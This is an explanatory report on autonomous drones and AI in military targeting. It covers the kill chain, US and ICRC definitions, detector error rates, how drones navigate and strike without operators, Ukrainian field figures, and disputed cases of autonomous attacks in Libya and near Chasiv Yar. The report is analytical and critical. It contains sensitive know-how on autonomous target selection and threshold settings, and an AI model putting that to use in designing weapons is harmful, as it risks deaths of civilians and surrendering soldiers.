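# Autonomous Drones and AI in Military and Nuclear Decisions

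## From detecting a target to striking it: the steps and who decides

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Land mines are a simple, old example. Newer kinds include small drones with cameras and computers that can recognise vehicles and buildings. Armed forces also use artificial intelligence (AI) in separate software that sorts intelligence or recommends targets to commanders. Governments are debating how large a role such software should have in the command of nuclear forces.

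An attack involves many separate decisions, and a machine can take over some of them while people keep the rest. For example, a drone may steer itself around a hill while a person still chooses what it destroys. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns drones that make that choice themselves, such as by picking one lorry out of ten on a road. It is therefore useful to ask which decisions people have handed to a particular system.

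### One strike, step by step

The targeting cycle is the armed forces' term for the steps from finding a target to assessing the results of an attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a US doctrine publication, separates deliberate targeting, which schedules attacks on targets already known to exist, from dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. Dynamic targeting has six steps: find, fix (locate), track, target (select), engage (attack) and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain", according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial military reference.

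Suppose a reconnaissance drone is circling over a road behind the front, and an enemy rocket launcher is under the trees beside the road. To *find* the launcher, somebody has to watch hours of video and notice its shape. Recognition software can scan the same video and draw a box around anything that resembles a vehicle.

To *fix* a target is to establish exactly where and what it is. Italy's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016) places positive identification of a dynamic target in this step. An analyst compares the picture with other reports and judges whether the shape is a launcher, a lorry or a decoy. Software can compute coordinates and gather the other reports. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes how Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, merges messages from civilians with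 feeds from drones, commercial satellites and acoustic sensors.

The launcher may drive off while the analyst works, so a camera operator has to *track* it. Software does this well, because following a patch of pixels from one frame to the next is much easier than identifying what the patch shows.

The step that doctrine calls *target* includes the decision to attack. An officer considers whether the launcher is worth using a weapon on, who lives nearby, whether friendly aircraft are in the way and whether orders permit the strike. Software can list the weapons within reach, check the airspace and rank the candidates by priority.

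The crew then *engages*, which means a pilot flies an attack drone into the launcher. Software can navigate and also provide terminal guidance, steering the drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has already chosen. Ukraine's defence ministry described interceptor drones of this sort in June 2026. Outlook India (2026) reports that the operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor does the rest. Last, somebody *assesses* whether the launcher is destroyed, either by watching the footage or by letting software compare images from before and after the strike. The result determines whether a second drone follows.

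Software can help at each of these steps and still leave the decision to attack with the officer. With an autonomous weapon, the human decision comes first, when someone activates the weapon. It then carries out the steps from find to engage by itself, perhaps many minutes later and against an object that nobody on its own side has looked at.

### Who authorises an attack

The officer who approves the strike on the launcher gets that authority from the chain of command. In the US system that the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe, a joint force commander, who leads a force drawn from several services, sets objectives and priorities, issues criteria for identifying targets, and decides how much approval authority to delegate. Subordinate commanders for air, land and sea develop targets and nominate them for a prioritised list. The intelligence staff supplies the analysis and the operations staff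 coordinates the execution. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against whom a unit may use force, but the commander makes the decision. A lower-level unit plans the details and carries out the attack.

For a target that may vanish within minutes, most of this has to happen beforehand. The commander announces in advance that rocket launchers are a priority and names the conditions under which a subordinate may strike one. At the bottom of the chain the group is small. CSIS gives the typical crew on both sides in Ukraine as a pilot for each drone, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who makes the engagement call. (Nuclear weapons have a separate and much narrower chain.)

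A human starts every one of these chains, even when the weapon is autonomous. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, makes this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). Some people describe the systems as making a decision, it says, but a human always decides to launch the weapon, and humans remain accountable for the lawfulness of the attack. This is correct, but a person who sends a drone to strike whatever launcher it may come across knows far less about what it will hit than a person who sends it to strike a launcher on a screen.

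### In, on and out of the loop

People commonly describe the human role in terms of a loop. With a human *in* the loop, an attack cannot proceed until a person approves it. With a human *on* the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the individual attack once the system is activated. Outlook India notes that these are not agreed legal categories. A supervisor is on the loop whether they have two seconds or ten minutes to stop an attack, because the terms cover only whether a person can intervene, not whether they have the time or information to do it sensibly.

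The same hardware can fall at different points on this scale. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts the human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, argues from this case that the label depends as much on the owner's policy as on the engineering. An investigator who recovers the wreck of such a drone can therefore learn what it was able to do, but that may differ from how its owner ran it.

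### Two definitions, and one drone under several labels

The most influential official definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the Pentagon, which first issued its policy in November 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the change has little effect. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to issue an update, which may change the wording again. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early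 September deadline, so the definitions here are those of January 2023.

The American definition depends on the word "select". Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may find, track, identify and prioritise potential targets, time its own shot and home in by itself. A fire-and-forget missile can therefore be semi-autonomous even though nobody can recall it, provided the crew uses it in a way that makes its seeker likely to encounter only the chosen target. A specific target group is a particular formation of tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. The term excludes a general class of targets, and even a particular model of tank.

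The ICRC defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words, as weapons that "select and engage" targets without human intervention, and also describes how they work. After a human activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the use of force based on a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. In a newer position paper, the ICRC (2026) explains that the user therefore cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target defined beforehand.

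The two bodies would agree on most systems. They disagree about mines, which the ICRC counts as unsophisticated autonomous weapons but the American directive does not cover, and they probably also disagree about groups of targets. The table applies both definitions to a single drone with a camera and recognition software. Neither body has ruled on these cases, so the labels are interpretations of the two texts.

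| Order given to the drone | What the person selected | Label under the Department of Defense definition | Label under the ICRC definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike the launcher marked on this screen | A single object | Semi-autonomous | Not an autonomous weapon |
| Strike the tank formation now on the northern road | A specific group | Semi-autonomous | Probably autonomous, if software picks each tank by matching a profile |
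| Strike any launcher of this model within this square | A class of object | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Strike the fuel depot at this location | An area | Semi-autonomous if the depot is the target, autonomous if the target is the tank or lorry inside it that the software picks | Probably autonomous, if a profile match triggers the strike |

The last row is the troublesome one, because a military can describe almost any attack as an attack on a place. This problem has already come up in a reported Russian strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, where operators sent the drone to the station and its software apparently chose which object to hit there.

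The second row is also less certain than it looks. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm then searches the area for single tanks that presumably belonged to the formation, it is hard to say that the operator selected them. The directive does not settle how closely connected targets must be to count as a group.

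CSIS has a different objection to the American definition. It argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets to drones will soon select and engage targets in exactly the American sense, so the definition should cover any such "agent", whether or not it is inside a munition. The ICRC's paper on autonomous weapons excludes decision-support systems, meaning software that sorts information or recommends targets to a person who decides. Under the ICRC's approach, a headquarters program that picks a thousand targets for an officer to approve raises no question of weapon autonomy. That seems too narrow if the approval is a formality, but the wider American-style category would include a great deal of ordinary military software.

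### Mines, ship guns and the Harpy

Weapons that choose their own targets predate modern AI by decades. A mine goes off when something matches its crude target profile, such as a weight or a magnetic field. Close-in weapon systems, the rapid-fire guns that defend warships against missiles, can detect, track and shoot by themselves while a sailor supervises. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, is the closest predecessor of today's attack drones. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that can wait in the air for a target. It detects enemy radars by their emissions and dives on them without anyone designating the individual radar. According to Just Security, the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

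Armed forces have kept tight control over such weapons, except for mines. The ICRC's 2025 paper found that militaries generally use the weapons only against missiles, radars, warships and similar military objects, mostly where civilians are absent. Many of the weapons do not move, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. The ICRC also sees investment moving towards weapons for more kinds of targets and places.

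### Jamming, speed and the shortage of operators

Jamming is the most immediate reason to automate more of a strike. An ordinary drone depends on a radio link to its pilot, which CSIS calls "the tether", and electronic warfare, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut it. A drone that loses its link in the last kilometre usually misses. Terminal guidance solves much of this problem without making the weapon autonomous, because it can steer the drone to a target that a person chose before the link failed. The case for more autonomy is that the link may fail before anyone has seen a target, and the drone is then wasted unless it can find one by itself.

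Speed matters most in defence. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds, and a crew facing twenty of them cannot consider each in turn. The Department of Defense's directive therefore exempts from senior review supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", so long as they fire at objects rather than people. Speed matters less in attack because few targets on land must be struck within 50 seconds, although each side can fear that the other will shorten its kill chain first.

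Drone operators are in short supply because so many drones are in use. CSIS reports that Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and that it takes three to six people to hit one target with a first-person-view drone (a small drone steered through video goggles). At that ratio, a thousand simultaneous strikes would require three to six thousand people. An army that can buy drones faster than it can train crews has a strong motive to let one person oversee many drones. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* links the move to a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones.

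### Why the surroundings matter as much as the detector

Once software selects the target, its errors become attacks. Recognition software errs in two ways: it misses some real targets, and it raises the alarm at some things that are not targets. Tests can measure both. A commander needs a different number, the probability that an object is a real target given that the alarm has gone off, and this depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real targets are among everything the detector examines:

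P(real given alarm) = p·s / (p·s + (1−p)·f)

Here p is the base rate, s is the detection rate (the share of real targets that set off the alarm) and f is the false-alarm rate (the share of other objects that set it off). The fraction is the number of correct alarms divided by the number of all alarms, correct and false.

In a hypothetical example, a drone examines 10,000 vehicles on an ordinary road, of which 100 (1%) are rocket launchers. Its detector catches 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 5% of the other vehicles. It raises 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones (5% of 9,900), so about 16% of its alarms are correct. Over a military compound where half the vehicles are launchers, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For 90% of alarms to be correct on the road, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to roughly 0.1%.

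The formula helps explain why the older weapons caused less trouble than their autonomy might suggest. Hardly anything except a missile flies at a warship like a missile, so p is high before the gun's software assesses the target. Similarly, when an operator marks one launcher on a screen, the operator has already identified the target, and terminal guidance only has to keep tracking it. If the order is to strike any launcher within a square, however, the software must find the launchers itself, and p is only their base rate among everything in the square, including civilian lorries.

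It also shows how much a human check could help. If somebody reviewed those 590 alarms with the same error rates as the detector, about 90 real launchers and 25 other vehicles would pass, and an approved target would be real 78% of the time. But this holds only if the reviewer's errors are independent of the detector's. A reviewer who gets the same blurred image, with a box already drawn around the lorry, is likely to repeat some of the detector's mistakes. The value of f will also change from what it was in tests, because an enemy who wants the drones wasted will put out decoys and disguise launchers as lorries.

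## How a drone finds and attacks a target without an operator

A crew flying a drone over a video link keeps it on course, looks for vehicles, identifies them, picks one and holds the camera on it until the drone hits. To attack without an operator, a drone needs software for each of these jobs, and manufacturers often develop the pieces separately. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She found that, as of March 2025, drones in Ukraine had some of the pieces but typically did not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target by themselves, though some have come closer since.

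### Navigating without satellites

Most drones find their position from satellite signals such as GPS, which are weak and easy to jam. A drone that loses these signals can estimate its position by adding up its movements since the last known point. Visual odometry does this with a camera, by measuring how the ground shifts from one image to the next. But small errors accumulate. If the error is 2% of the distance flown, the estimated position is wrong by 4 kilometres after a 200-kilometre flight.

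The drone corrects the error by matching terrain images. Before the flight, the crew loads satellite pictures and terrain data for the route. In the air, software compares them with the camera's view. When features such as a river bend and a crossroads match, it takes that place on the map as the drone's position. CSIS reports that some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate this way, often along routes of more than 1,000 waypoints that avoid air defences and cross a 60-kilometre belt of jamming at the border. Irina Terekh, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Fire Point, says in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) that her company uses this method for the last correction before the target.

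Camera navigation needs distinct features on the ground. Drones from the American manufacturer Skydio could at first navigate visually only below 30 metres, because the view from higher up had too few features. The company later raised the limit to 300 metres. Fresh snow, open water or a town that shelling has flattened since the satellite picture was taken would cause similar trouble. A wrong match can be worse than no match, because the drone then searches the wrong area, and keeping it away from civilians often depends on the choice of area.

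### Detecting, classifying and ranking

Over the search area, software looks for objects of interest in the camera images (detection) and works out what each one most likely is (classification). A neural network, a statistical model that developers fit to large numbers of labelled examples, usually does both. For each object, it returns a box around it, a label and a score, such as "lorry, 0.83". One Ukrainian product, ZIR, has labels for infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery, air-defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks. According to CSIS, the distance at which such software recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

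Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, told UNN that the software compares camera images with examples loaded earlier and steers towards whatever matches, without understanding the situation as an operator does. This is a simplification, since a neural network does not usually store its training images, but he is right about the limitation. The software's score measures how closely an object resembles the examples and does not reflect why a lorry is there or who is inside.

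If several objects qualify, the software must rank them. CSIS says the criteria could include threat, distance from friendly troops and the aims of the mission. A simple method is a priority list written before launch, with launchers above tanks and tanks above lorries, and the highest score breaking ties. Such a list ranks targets by military value and doesn't account for a family standing beside the launcher unless the developers gave the software a way to detect people and a rule about them.

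### Tracking, attacking and aborting

Once it has a target, the software must follow it from image to image while the drone manoeuvres. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS a module in which one algorithm follows the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Onboard tracking has a large advantage over a remote pilot, whose signal is delayed by two to three seconds, according to CSIS. A lorry driving at 64 km/h covers 36 to 53 metres in that time. Tracking can fail when the lorry passes behind trees, because the software may pick up a different one on the far side.

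The drone then either attacks or breaks off. While the radio link works, an operator may be able to intervene. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, for example, the pilot can still make small corrections after locking on. Without a link, the drone can abort only for preprogrammed reasons, such as a lost track, a score below the limit or the end of the permitted time. A child walking up to the lorry in the last five seconds will not stop the attack unless the drone was programmed to abort in that case.

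### Terminal guidance and selection inside an area

This software can serve two different kinds of attack. In one, called terminal guidance, a person selects the target and the drone steers itself to it. Amy McAuliffe of the University of Notre Dame recounts in Salon that in November 2025 a Ukrainian drone struck what was probably a Russian tank after losing its radio link. A person had already selected the tank. The degree of automation does not reliably show which kind of attack is taking place. Ukraine's defence minister credited one interceptor drone with automating 95% of an interception, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*, but an operator still picks the incoming aircraft.

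The alternative is to give the drone an area and let it find a target there, as Ukraine does with the American-made Hornet, which it uses against supply vehicles. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes says Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them (quoted in Teslova, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, 2026). A defence source told Rozouvan that Ukraine had used over 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most strikes relied on AI "guidance and targeting" (*Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, 2026). That description does not show how often a person approved the individual target.

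Official assurances can also be ambiguous. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* (2026), says a human still decides whether to carry out a strike. In the English version of the statement in LB.ua's *Brave1 explains how it tests drone auto-targeting on moving ground targets* (2026), the human decides whether to use artificial intelligence. An officer who launches a Hornet towards a stretch of road has clearly decided to use artificial intelligence, but has decided on the strike only if "a strike" means sending out the drone rather than attacking a particular lorry.

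Even with terminal guidance, the pilot formally selects the target by locking on to it, but the software may have identified it first. A Ukrainian soldier told Vasyl Martyshchenko of Radio Svoboda (2026) that the pilot may not see a target at all while the AI marks it with a square from a kilometre away.

When the drone selects the target, the crew controls that choice in advance through the settings. For example, the crew might order it to strike any rocket launcher inside a given square between 14:00 and 14:40 with a score of at least 0.8. The area determines which objects the drone will come across. The time limit matters because a road that was empty at dawn may be full of commuters by eight. The target classes exclude other categories, such as cars, as far as the classifier can tell them apart. The confidence threshold is the score above which the software treats an object as a target.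 The chance that an object is a launcher depends on how common launchers are among the objects the drone scans as well as on the score, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance.

### Five military vehicles among a hundred objects

Suppose the area holds 100 objects, of which 5 are military vehicles and 95 are cars, tractors, sheds and other civilian objects. The detector finds 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian objects. On average, it flags 4.5 military vehicles (90% of 5) and 4.75 civilian objects (5% of 95), so about half its detections are wrong. A drone that dives on the first object it flags is about as likely to hit a civilian object as a military one.

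The crew can raise the threshold so that the software discards weaker matches, which removes false detections but also some real ones. The figures below are again invented, and every real detector has its own trade-off.

| Threshold | Military vehicles detected | False-alarm rate | True detections | False detections | Share of detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 5% | 4.5 | 4.75 | 51% |
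| Strict | 70% | 1% | 3.5 | 0.95 | 21% |
| Very strict | 40% | 0.1% | 2 | 0.1 | 5% |

With the very strict setting, nearly every detection is correct, but three of the five military vehicles go undetected. Many drones would find no target and come down unused. A commander under pressure therefore has a reason to choose the lenient setting, which puts the people in the other 95 objects at risk.

Detections made with a strict threshold also become less reliable when real targets leave the area. If four of the five military vehicles leave before the drone arrives, the strict detector will on average mark 0.7 true targets and 0.95 false ones among the 96 remaining objects, so 58% of its detections will be wrong instead of 21%. Ranking detections by score can help if real targets tend to score higher than lookalikes, because a drone that surveys the whole area first can attack the best match instead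 of the first one.

### Where recognition fails

Error rates measured in a test may not hold in different conditions. CSIS found that fog, rain, snow and darkness make ordinary and infrared cameras much less effective, and that dense towns often confuse even sophisticated software and trained operators. If snow cut detection in the example above from 90% to 60% and doubled false alarms to 10%, the detector would mark 3 military vehicles and 9.5 civilian objects, so about three quarters of its detections would be wrong.

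Decoys are a deliberate version of the same problem. Both armies in Ukraine put out inflatable tanks and false guns. CSIS says that AI software counters decoys that fool the human eye, but also that decoys confound recognition algorithms and are among their most pressing problems. These claims seem to conflict, but they may both be true at different times. Developers can retrain a model on recent decoys, and a thermal camera can show whether an engine has been running, but the enemy can then change the decoys or put a heater inside.

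Civilian objects that resemble military ones are a harder problem, because even a correct label may not show whether an object is military. Armies move supplies in ordinary lorries and vans, and from above a lorry carrying shells can look exactly like one carrying flour. A higher confidence threshold doesn't separate the two, because both are lorries. The usual ways to tell them apart are to follow the vehicle to its destination or use other intelligence, which a drone on a single short flight can rarely do.

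The law of war protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, but their uniforms and body heat still fit a target profile for infantry. To spare them, a detector would have to recognise raised hands, a white cloth or an injured man lying still, from above and in poor light. Healthy soldiers also lie still when they hear a drone, so stillness alone doesn't show that a man is wounded. Bondar's study opens with a captured Russian who had seen only drones until he surrendered. A pilot watching such a man on a screen can call off the attack, but an autonomous weapon will continue unless it has a suitable abort rule.

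Nobody can recall a drone after it loses its link, unless the designers provided another channel. An expert interviewed by UNN gave the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone, develops a fault on the way and becomes a danger to friendly troops or civilians. Even a working drone may need to be recalled, because that flight takes two hours at 100 km/h, and in that time friendly troops may advance into the area or a ceasefire may begin.

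### Hit rates in Ukraine

The best-known figures on how well AI guidance works come from Bondar's CSIS study, which reports that it raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. Elsewhere the study gives 10–15% for most small, cheap attack drones and 30–50% for highly skilled pilots. It also reports that one or two AI-guided drones often achieve what used to take eight or nine. This fits the percentages, since a drone with a 12% chance of hitting needs about eight attempts per hit on average and one with a 75% chance needs 1.3. But all the figures come from the same interviews, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

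These figures are estimates by soldiers and manufacturers, and some of those manufacturers sell the guidance. The study also says guided drones are "three to four times" more likely to succeed, but a rise from 15% to 75% would be fivefold. Compared with a skilled pilot's 40%, the gain is less than double. The comparison may also overstate the software's benefit if units gave their few guided drones to better crews or used them on easier targets. A "success" may not destroy the target, because operators expect the drone to land within a reasonable radius, which will probably hit a tank somewhere but not necessarily destroy it. Guidance probably helps average pilots a lot, though the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

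Figures based on fewer launches deserve even more caution. RBC-Ukraine, citing the French newspaper Le Monde, reports that the first ten launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit their targets. A module with a true hit rate of 80% would produce that result about one time in nine.

AI-guided drones were rare when Bondar wrote. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, compared with nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Bondar estimated that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of its 2025 purchases, according to Breaking Defense (2025). McAuliffe wrote in September 2026 that there were no reliable numbers, but that drones with these functions still seemed to be a small percentage of the millions deployed.

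That same month, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting number, so the increase could be from 100 to 1,000 or from 5,000 to 50,000. Hits would also rise tenfold, with no improvement in accuracy, if Ukraine launched ten times as many guided drones.

The ministry also reported its first large test under a single scenario. Drones from seven companies had to fly 2 kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their products for procurement.

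This is better evidence than interviews because every company faced the same task, but three attempts give little information about accuracy. If a drone hits with probability p on each attempt, and attempts are independent, it passes with probability 3p² − 2p³. At a hit rate of 75%, that is 84%, so six passes out of seven is about the expected result. But even at a hit rate of 60%, there is a 23% chance that at least six of the seven would pass. The ministry described no jamming, decoys or civilian traffic. The test therefore measured whether drones could acquire and hit a vehicle, but not how often they would pick the wrong one.

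### The Swedish demonstration

In a demonstration in Sweden in January 2026, a drone selected its own target. The arms manufacturer BAE Systems Bofors supplied the drone, a low-cost loitering munition, and the Swedish AI company Scaleout Systems supplied the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* (2026), the drone searched for about 200 seconds, detected and located several potential targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds, and the drone did all the computing on board.

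People had set the mission's parameters, including the type of vehicle to engage. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a pilot stood by to take over and that the radio link stayed up throughout. The mission did not need the link, but nobody tested what would happen if jamming cut it. BAE did not mention the strike in its release, so Scaleout is the main source for that part of the account.

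The demonstration shows that a small drone with a modest AI model can search for targets, rank them and attack in one uninterrupted sequence. In a separate test in the snow at −18°C, Scaleout ran its software on a computer board that hobbyists can buy. However, one successful mission is not enough to estimate an error rate, and the published accounts do not describe a difficult search among civilian vehicles. By late September 2026, there was no NATO procurement order for the system, and nobody had reported using it in combat.

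### Several drones together

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide up work. If one person launches ten drones that don't coordinate with each other, that is a salvo. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) says swarms depend on AI for communication between drones, targeting, distributing tasks and avoiding collisions.

The simplest benefit of sharing information between drones is that they can divide up targets. If three drones each pick one of three equally attractive vehicles at random, there is only a 22% chance that they pick three different ones, and on average they cover 2.1 of the three. Drones that share their choices can cover all three. They can also coordinate the timing of their attacks, or send a second drone only if the first has failed.

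Ukraine already uses small swarms of drones that coordinate their own attacks. Software from the company Swarmer typically runs three drones, one for reconnaissance and two bombers, according to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*. The operator sets the zone, orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance video and can abort, so a person still selects the targets. The drones coordinate when each bomber attacks, based on distance, battery and remaining bombs, and continue until they register the target as destroyed. The three drones need a crew of three, an operator, a planner and a navigator, so a swarm of this size does little to relieve the shortage of personnel. Swarmer had tested the software with up to 25 drones and designed it for 690.

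Other companies advertise more drones per operator. Auterion, an American drone-software company, says a single operator directed three drones against three targets in a live-fire test in Florida on 13 January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. Saab, the Swedish arms company, has software that lets one soldier control up to 100 reconnaissance drones, according to heise online's *Military drone swarm technology from Saab*. Reconnaissance is the easier case because a wrong identification does not immediately kill anyone. In another Auterion demonstration, several drones struck an inflatable tank in quick succession. This showed that the drones could synchronise their strikes and keep out of each other's way, as Army Recognition's *Auterion's AI swarm drone strike test signals the future battlefield* reports. In a war, an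 inflatable tank would be a decoy, and the drones that struck it would be wasted.

Drones can reduce recognition errors by viewing an object from different sides and comparing results. The benefit is limited because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If one drone labels a farm lorry as a launcher and passes that label to the others, the swarm may attack the lorry with three drones instead of one. The drones also need radio links to each other. These links are harder to jam than a link to a distant pilot because they are shorter, but drones that lose them go back to choosing targets separately.

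## Which fully autonomous attacks are confirmed

The Swedish demonstration showed that a small drone can find, rank and strike a target by itself. Establishing whether any drone has done so in a war is harder, because a drone that chose its own target can leave the same wreckage as one whose pilot chose the target, and armies rarely publish the settings they launched a drone with.

An attack counts as fully autonomous here if software selected the target and nobody could approve or stop the attack after activation. Both conditions need evidence, because a drone with no radio link may be flying to coordinates that somebody typed in, and a drone that can recognise lorries may still have a pilot watching through its camera. The table compares the main cases since 2020 on both conditions, the harm done and the source of the claim.

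| Case | Did software select the target? | Was there a link to an operator? | Was anyone harmed? | Who says so, and on what evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Possibly | The drone could reportedly attack without one | No confirmed deaths | UN experts, partly from confidential sources |
| Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, 2024 | Yes, according to the developer | No | Two soldiers found dead afterwards | The developer, from a later drone flight |
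| Russian V2U, from 2025 | Its equipment allows this | Yes in early examples, apparently not in later ones | No reported deaths before July 2026 | Ukrainian military intelligence and analysts, from wreckage |
| Russian Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026 | Probably, at a petrol station that operators chose | No | Three civilians killed | Ukrainian officials and experts, from wreckage and code |
| Ukrainian drone, Crimea, date unknown | Yes, according to a former minister | No | No reported deaths | The former minister, in an interview |

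Zaporizhzhia is the best documented of these cases and the only one with both physical evidence and named victims, but even there, what the software chose is inferred.

### Libya, 2020

In spring 2020, Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish support, drove commander Khalifa Haftar's forces back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. According to the Panel, it was programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator. Several articles, including Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, presented this as possibly the first killing by an autonomous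 drone.

The Panel's text supports a weaker conclusion, because it attributes the attacks to remotely piloted aircraft or the Kargu-2, so a pilot may have carried out any particular attack. Even if a Kargu-2 was used, it may have been connected to an operator at the time, although it can attack without a connection. The passage gives no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 strike. For its account of the fighting as a whole, the Panel cites confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, published studies, its own analysis and social media commentary. Its firmest finding about the Kargu-2 concerns the embargo. It identified the weapon in Libya on 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible for the transfer.

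Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces an analysis by James Vincent of the technology site The Verge. Vincent noted that the Panel never explicitly said unsupervised drones had killed people, but he took its phrase "significant casualties" to refer to Haftar's troops. In the Panel's text, the phrase directly follows a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems, and the rest of the sentence is about operating them in a passive mode. The casualties therefore seem to be missile systems, which leaves even less evidence of deaths from the Kargu-2.

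Experts whom Vincent interviewed disagreed about how much to infer from the Panel's wording. Zachary Kallenborn, a drone researcher, thought it "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London said that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, but that we don't necessarily know whether it was. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, so it is hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

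The manufacturer's statements don't settle the question. STM's advertising described onboard machine learning that could respond to targets such as vehicles and people, but Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reports that the company denied the capability after the UN findings. Companies have reason to exaggerate a feature when advertising it and to play it down once investigators link it to an embargo violation.

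### Ten quadcopters near Chasiv Yar, 2024

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a trial two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) recounts that ten drones cut their communications near Chasiv Yar, a heavily contested town west of Bakhmut, then searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked. The company called this setting "Terminator mode". According to Niles's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said the drones would kill everything they saw in the area.

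If this account is accurate, it was a fully autonomous attack on people. But the drones sent back no video. The company later flew remotely piloted drones over the area and found two dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. On such a contested part of the front, artillery or an ordinary drone could have killed the soldiers before or after the test. Pictures of the area from just before the launch would help rule out earlier attacks, but not attacks between the test and the later flight. It is also unclear what most of the ten drones hit, since the company found only two bodies and a truck.

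Kokhanovskyy's account is more credible because he spoke under his own name, claimed a modest result and contradicted his government's position that people make the final decision. But he sells drones, and a reputation for advanced software helps sell them. Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions, Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and his company has not repeated it.

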